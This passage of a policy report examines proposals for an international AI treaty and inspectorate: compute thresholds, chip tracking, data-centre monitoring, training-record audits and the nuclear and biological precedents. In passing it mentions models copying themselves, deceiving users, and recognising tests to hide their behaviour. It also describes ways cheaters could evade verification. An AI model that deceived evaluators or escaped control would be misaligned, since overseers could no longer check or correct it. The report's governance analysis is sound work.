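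MIRI's draft allows a country to withdraw with a year's notice, but the country would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for so strict a condition. Great powers have left treaties on easier terms, as the United States did in 2002 when it left its missile defence treaty with Russia, and it is hard to imagine an American president giving up the country's AI industry in order to withdraw.

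### Milder proposals

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, such as launching nuclear weapons, copying itself without permission or continuing to run after people have lost control of it. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

Red lines would leave most AI development unrestricted, which makes them easier to defend than a general halt. But someone has to decide when a model has crossed one. Models passed most of the British institute's self-replication tests in 2025, so a strict ban on systems able to copy themselves might cover products on sale today. A ban on actual copying would apply only after something had gone wrong.

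A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". The statement includes no way to measure either condition, or to tell before training whether a system would be superintelligent. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly to show how such a ban could work in practice.

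The 2026 proposals aim to slow AI development rather than stop it. In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder pointed out. Governments would get the means to slow AI down and decide later whether to use them. Altman said in the same month that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

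Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI lists his three steps as outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. In November Amodei also proposed a wait between one powerful model and the next.

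| Proposal | What it would ban or slow | Until when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | No end date | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Specified dangerous uses and behaviours | Permanently | Governments, through an agreement still to be negotiated |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
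| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing yet; it asks for the tools to slow automated AI research | Not specified | Governments and industry, with the United States taking the lead |
| Amodei's proposals | The step from one powerful model to the next | A wait of 60 to 90 days for each such model | Public authorities, if lawmakers adopt his plan |

A compulsory wait slows AI development most when AI is speeding it up most, whereas a fixed compute cap becomes less effective at that time. Suppose a company needs four months to build each new model. A three-month wait extends the cycle to seven months, and progress falls to 57% of its former speed. If AI then cuts the building time to one month, the same wait extends the cycle from one month to four, and progress falls to 25% of what it would have been. But unless somebody can refuse permission when the wait ends, a company could confirm during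 those three months that its model is dangerous and still use it afterward.

The milder proposals could also be steps towards a stricter treaty. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft all at once. It describes a path on which the United States and China first share limited information, then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The incident channel announced in September is an early step on this path. Advance notice of training runs would be a useful next step, because it would not commit either country to slowing down and would show each whether the other tells the truth.

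### The draft agreement's answers to the six questions

These answers treat MIRI's draft as if it were in force.

1. Which risks does it cover? Extinction and loss of control through superintelligence, which no existing law treats as a separate category. It would also stop misuse from growing with each new generation of models, but would do little about misuse of the models people already have.

2. When do its duties begin? Before training starts, for any run above 10^22 operations, whether or not the developer plans to release the model. Owners of large chip clusters would have 120 days to register them and move them to monitored sites.

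3. Who checks? American and Chinese inspectors, the Coalition Technical Body and each country's own intelligence services. Either of the two leading powers could refuse a short-notice inspection on its own territory.

4. Who can stop development? The Coalition Technical Body could pause a monitored training run, and inspectors from either leading country could prevent one from starting. Larger runs would be illegal.

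5. Whom does it bind? Every member state, which would have to impose the rules on its companies, researchers and armed forces. Non-members would have no duties under it but could lose access to chips and, in the extreme case, face attack.

6. Does it keep pace with the technology? The director-general could change thresholds the same day, faster than any legislature. A change would last beyond 30 days only if Washington and Beijing both approved, and the draft has no good answer yet to AI research by models that already exist.

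## An international inspectorate for AI, and how compliance could be checked

A treaty that limits AI training can work only if violations can be detected. Most ideas for checking compliance borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The IAEA writes rules for keeping civilian nuclear material out of weapons, sends inspectors to check whether countries follow them, and helps its members use nuclear technology for power and medicine. It cannot punish a country itself, but its board can report a breach to the UN Security Council.

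In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and other leaders proposed an international body to oversee AI development, which Støre compared to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally prefers a similar body inside the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that he would keep other forms open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. Hindustan Times pointed out that the leaders' call creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

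Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the international chemical-weapons inspectorate until 2018, also want governments to act. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

### An agency, a bargain or a joint project

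*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an International AI Agency could grow in stages. National AI security institutes would test models and compare their methods, and governments would turn the best methods into common standards. The agency would then check compliance. At first it might only confirm that companies had published the safety documents they promised, but later it would monitor data centres remotely and inspect them. The agency would not try to stop frontier AI. Like the IAEA, it would also spread the benefits, for example by helping poorer countries get skills and computing power.

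There is a precedent for expanding an inspectorate slowly, since the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The AI institutes already test models. But Belfield expected governments to agree on standards at the AI summits, and the summit held five months after he wrote shifted its focus away from safety.

An agency could instead inspect governments. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whether each country regulates its developers properly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, already works in roughly this way, setting common standards and auditing how well governments enforce them. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model than nuclear technology because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life, whereas governments closely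 guarded nuclear technology from the start.

Certifying states rather than companies would need fewer international inspectors and expose fewer trade secrets. But it relies on each government to police its own companies, which is a weak guarantee when that government wants them to win a race. Governments also have a reason to meet aviation standards because their airlines need to land abroad, whereas a developer can use a model internally without any foreign government's permission.

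Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Belfield's version of this bargain, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let a country import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. That would give Brazil or Kenya a good reason to join, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, which designs the chips, or on China, which is trying to make its own.

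A joint project would go furthest by moving the most dangerous work into one shared organisation. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would allow very high-risk AI only in an international laboratory and ban AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards exist.

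Checking compliance would be simpler under a joint project, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation. But whoever ran the project's laboratory would control the most powerful AI in the world, and there would be no rival project to expose its mistakes. An American-led project could also make China race harder.

### How small a site must inspectors be able to find?

An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about 29,000 days to reach 10^24 operations, the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. A thousand chips would take 29 days, and 16 would take about five years.

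| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 (EU threshold) | Time to 10^26 (California threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

MIRI's own estimate for 16 chips is two years instead of five. This implies that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, which developers can approach by using less precise numbers. Newer chips are several times faster than the H100, so a treaty should count computing power and not just chips.

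A developer would need about 320 H100s to reach 10^24 operations within three months. These would draw roughly as much electricity as a large supermarket, and satellites cannot reliably find a site that small. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellite searches rely mainly on spotting a data centre's cooling equipment and are reliable only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A stricter limit also leaves inspectors less time, which makes it harder to verify. A site just below 10 megawatts could pass MIRI's limit in about three days but would need nearly ten months to pass California's threshold.

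Existing chips are a bigger problem than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It linked 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a treaty's inspectors should do better. But if they missed 1% of the chips, about 200,000 would be outside their control. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks, though spreading them over many hidden sites would slow the work.

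Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail as training becomes cheaper. Tracking new chips and watching declared sites would remain feasible for longer. They studied only specialised AI chips and technical feasibility, not consumer graphics cards or political obstacles.

### What inspectors could check

The table draws mainly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

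| What to check | Usable today | New or still in research | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Factory and sales records | Nothing yet that goes far beyond records | An international registry that follows every AI chip |
| Chip location | Site visits, export papers, live video tours | Timing how fast a chip answers | Compulsory location checks under a treaty |
| Data centres | Power meters, satellite images, cloud companies' billing records | Recognising training when the operator is trying to disguise it | Chips that count or limit their own operations |
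| Training records | The developer's own logs | Repeating samples of a training run | Mathematical proof of everything a cluster did |
| People | National whistleblower laws and intelligence agencies | Nothing comparable | A protected channel to an international agency |

Chip production is the easiest place to start inspections because so few companies are involved. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that TSMC's AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Yet only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include inspections of chip factories, while seven include inspectors at data centres.

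More than two dozen researchers suggested a different approach in October 2026, and two of them explain it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, factories would make only chips that run existing models and cannot efficiently train new ones. Inspectors would have less need to watch what new chips do. But the factories would first have to change what they make, and the millions of chips already in use could still train models.

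Inspectors can check a chip's **location** in person, which is an established but intrusive method. A newer method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer. Signals travel at most 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. This could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip to another continent, but not which building it was in or what it was being used for.

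Inspectors can monitor data centres that owners have declared from outside the chips, by measuring power use and network traffic. In cooperative tests, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. If ten of 1,000 jobs were forbidden training runs and the software was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag about nine or ten of the forbidden runs, but also about 50 innocent jobs. Inspectors would need a second method to tell them apart. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to fool it.

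Meters built into the chips would be more direct. In one design Ansari describes, small circuits count down a licensed allowance of operations and block further work when it runs out. They would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but nobody has a working prototype. By one estimate Ansari cites, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

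The owner would also possess the chip and could try to tamper with it. Ansari argues that a meter doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell that somebody has tampered with it. Nuclear inspectors already rely on this principle when they seal a container.

**Training records** would let inspectors check what a developer claims to have done. The developer would save its data, its code and regular snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors would pick random stretches of the training, rerun them on chips they trust and compare the results with the next snapshot. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, 50 random checks would have a 92% chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.95^50). Small rounding differences between chips can make honest results diverge, so inspectors would have to allow some error, but not enough to hide cheating.

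This method cannot reveal a run that the developer never recorded. Inspectors therefore also have to account for all the chips' time. A company with 10,000 chips has a million chip-days available in 100 days. If its records accounted for 97% of them, the remaining 30,000 chip-days would be just enough for a secret run of 10^24 operations.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking a whole cluster by fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves it. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The developer could keep its data secret and show it to inspectors only in a dispute, when they could use the fingerprint to detect any alteration. This would help where two governments do not trust each other's chips.

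**People** may notice what technical monitoring misses. An engineer might know about a company's secret second cluster, and national intelligence agencies can intercept messages or recruit sources. But a small site employs few people, and those in an authoritarian country may be severely punished for speaking out. Someone reporting to an international agency would need protection from their own government, which national whistleblower laws do not provide.

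Whistleblowers would matter most for bans on research, because a researcher can have a new idea without using many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check compliance with such bans, but warns that the findings could also help people evade them.

No single check is good enough, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and reports from staff. Anyone cheating would have to get past all three. The chip features are years away, so an agency founded in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, power meters, records and informants. If inspectors still had doubts about a declared site, they could require its owner to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the most reliable fallback, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from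 one point.

A narrow rule can also become unnecessarily harsh when compliance is hard to check. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

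### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI most resembles nuclear technology in its supply chain, which may be even easier to control. Belfield notes that the dual-use goods controlled by nuclear exporters each have between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. Frontier training also requires large buildings, a great deal of power and months of work, much as enriching uranium does. These physical requirements are the best reply to the objection that AI is just software. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think that constraints on frontier development can be verified and independently audited.

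Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy is more pessimistic. He told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control. Three main differences between AI and nuclear technology support his view.

AI has civilian uses almost everywhere. Banks, hospitals and universities all have reasons to own AI chips, while few companies have a reason to own a uranium enrichment plant. AI inspectors would therefore enter far more ordinary workplaces than nuclear inspectors do, and come across far more trade secrets. A chip used for medical research could also be used for forbidden training the next day.

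A trained model can also be copied. An inspector can detect a theft of plutonium by measuring what is left in the store, but a stolen model remains on its owner's computers while the copy can spread to any number of others. A treaty that controls training then has little effect on the copy, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

There is also no agreed amount of computation that makes an AI model dangerous. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, a figure grounded in physics. A threshold of 10^24 or 10^26 operations is only a guess about when a model becomes dangerous, and it goes out of date as training methods improve. Inspectors would also have less time to detect a violation. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of weapons-usable material within about a month, because turning it into a bomb takes time. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed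 a limit of 10^24 operations in three days, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously rather than visit monthly.

The politics of nuclear control may be more useful for AI governance than the technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it believed the plan would lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) succeeded two decades later, after each superpower had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

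China could see an agency built on American export controls as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve an American advantage. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with mostly Chinese contributors, advocates a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. An inspectorate would have a better chance of getting into Chinese data centres if China helped choose its director and write its rules than if China first had to accept a permanent disadvantage.

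Governments can found an institution quickly when they agree on its job. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* cites the International Energy Agency, which was founded after the oil shock of the 1970s. But that agency's founders were oil-importing countries with a common interest, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to search the laboratories of two rival countries.

### Biological and chemical weapons

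The Biological Weapons Convention has banned an entire class of weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and Russia admitted the military cause only in 1992. A right to visit Sverdlovsk would have made the false story much harder to maintain, though inspectors might not have found the whole Soviet biological weapons programme.

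Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters while learning American defence and business secrets. AI companies could make the same objection. Their concern about secrets would be reasonable, so a treaty would need strict limits on what inspectors may copy or take home.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, supervised the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, the last of them in 2023. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, still used sarin in 2017, as the inspectorate's own investigators later found. Nuclear inspectors likewise visited declared sites in Iraq before 1991 without discovering its weapons programme. Governments later gave the IAEA wider rights to look beyond what a country declares.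 An AI agency should have such rights from the start, since there may be no chance to add them after a failure.

Which of these histories best fits AI depends on how much computing power a dangerous project needs. A project that needs 100,000 chips is large and hard to hide, like a uranium enrichment plant, while one that needs 16 is more like a biology laboratory, with ordinary equipment in an ordinary building. When training requires fewer chips, AI moves from the first case towards the second.

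### What counting chips cannot show

An inspector who confirms that a company trained a model with 9 × 10^23 operations, just under MIRI's limit, still does not know whether the model is safe. Two models could use the same number of operations, chips and kilowatt-hours, yet only one might deceive its users. Inspectors also cannot easily tell from hardware checks whether a permitted model is answering customers' questions or working on its successor, because the hardware runs the model in much the same way for both tasks.

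Someone therefore has to test the models themselves. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants an international authority modelled on drug regulators to do this, according to Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*. A company would have to provide evidence about a model's benefits and harms before releasing it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Finnish–Norwegian call published by the President of the Republic of Finland, similarly asks for compulsory tests before deployment and "sufficient access" for outside evaluators. Tests before release would still come too late for a model that is dangerous while it is still inside the company.

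Drug regulation is only a partial guide, because an AI model, unlike a medicine, might recognise a test and hide what it would otherwise do. Independent testers can reduce this problem with full access to the model, but they cannot yet rule it out. Regroup Playbook reports that some frontier developers have begun to give outside evaluators the same access as staff, but that auditors still have no globally recognised benchmark to measure models against.

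Keeping model testing separate from inspection would be sensible, because an evaluator who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon may learn how to build one. A Chinese inspector could count American chips without learning this. Each country's AI security institute could test its own developers' models by agreed methods, while the international agency checked the chips and audited the testing procedures. A certificate that a company had obeyed a compute limit should state that it does not show the model is safe.

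### An inspectorate's answers to the six questions

These answers assume an agency with the right to inspect AI companies and data centres, enforcing limits set by a separate treaty.

1. Which risks does it cover? Extinction and loss of control, to the extent that they come from large or secret training runs. It would need separate model tests to learn whether a permitted model is dangerous.

2. When do its duties begin? At the chip factory, before anyone starts training. Inspectors could therefore cover models that a developer never intends to release.

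3. Who checks? International inspectors would visit declared sites, with help from whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies in finding hidden ones. If the agency only certified states, national regulators would do most of the inspecting.

4. Who can stop development? The host government, unless the treaty also lets inspectors shut down a data centre. Chip-making countries could refuse further supplies.

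5. Whom does it bind? States that join, and companies through their laws. Access to chips would attract many countries, but Washington and Beijing would need other reasons to accept inspectors.

6. Does it keep pace with the technology? Inspectors could change their sampling and record checks within weeks, but meters inside chips would take more than five years to become widespread. Cheaper training would meanwhile shrink the sites they have to find.
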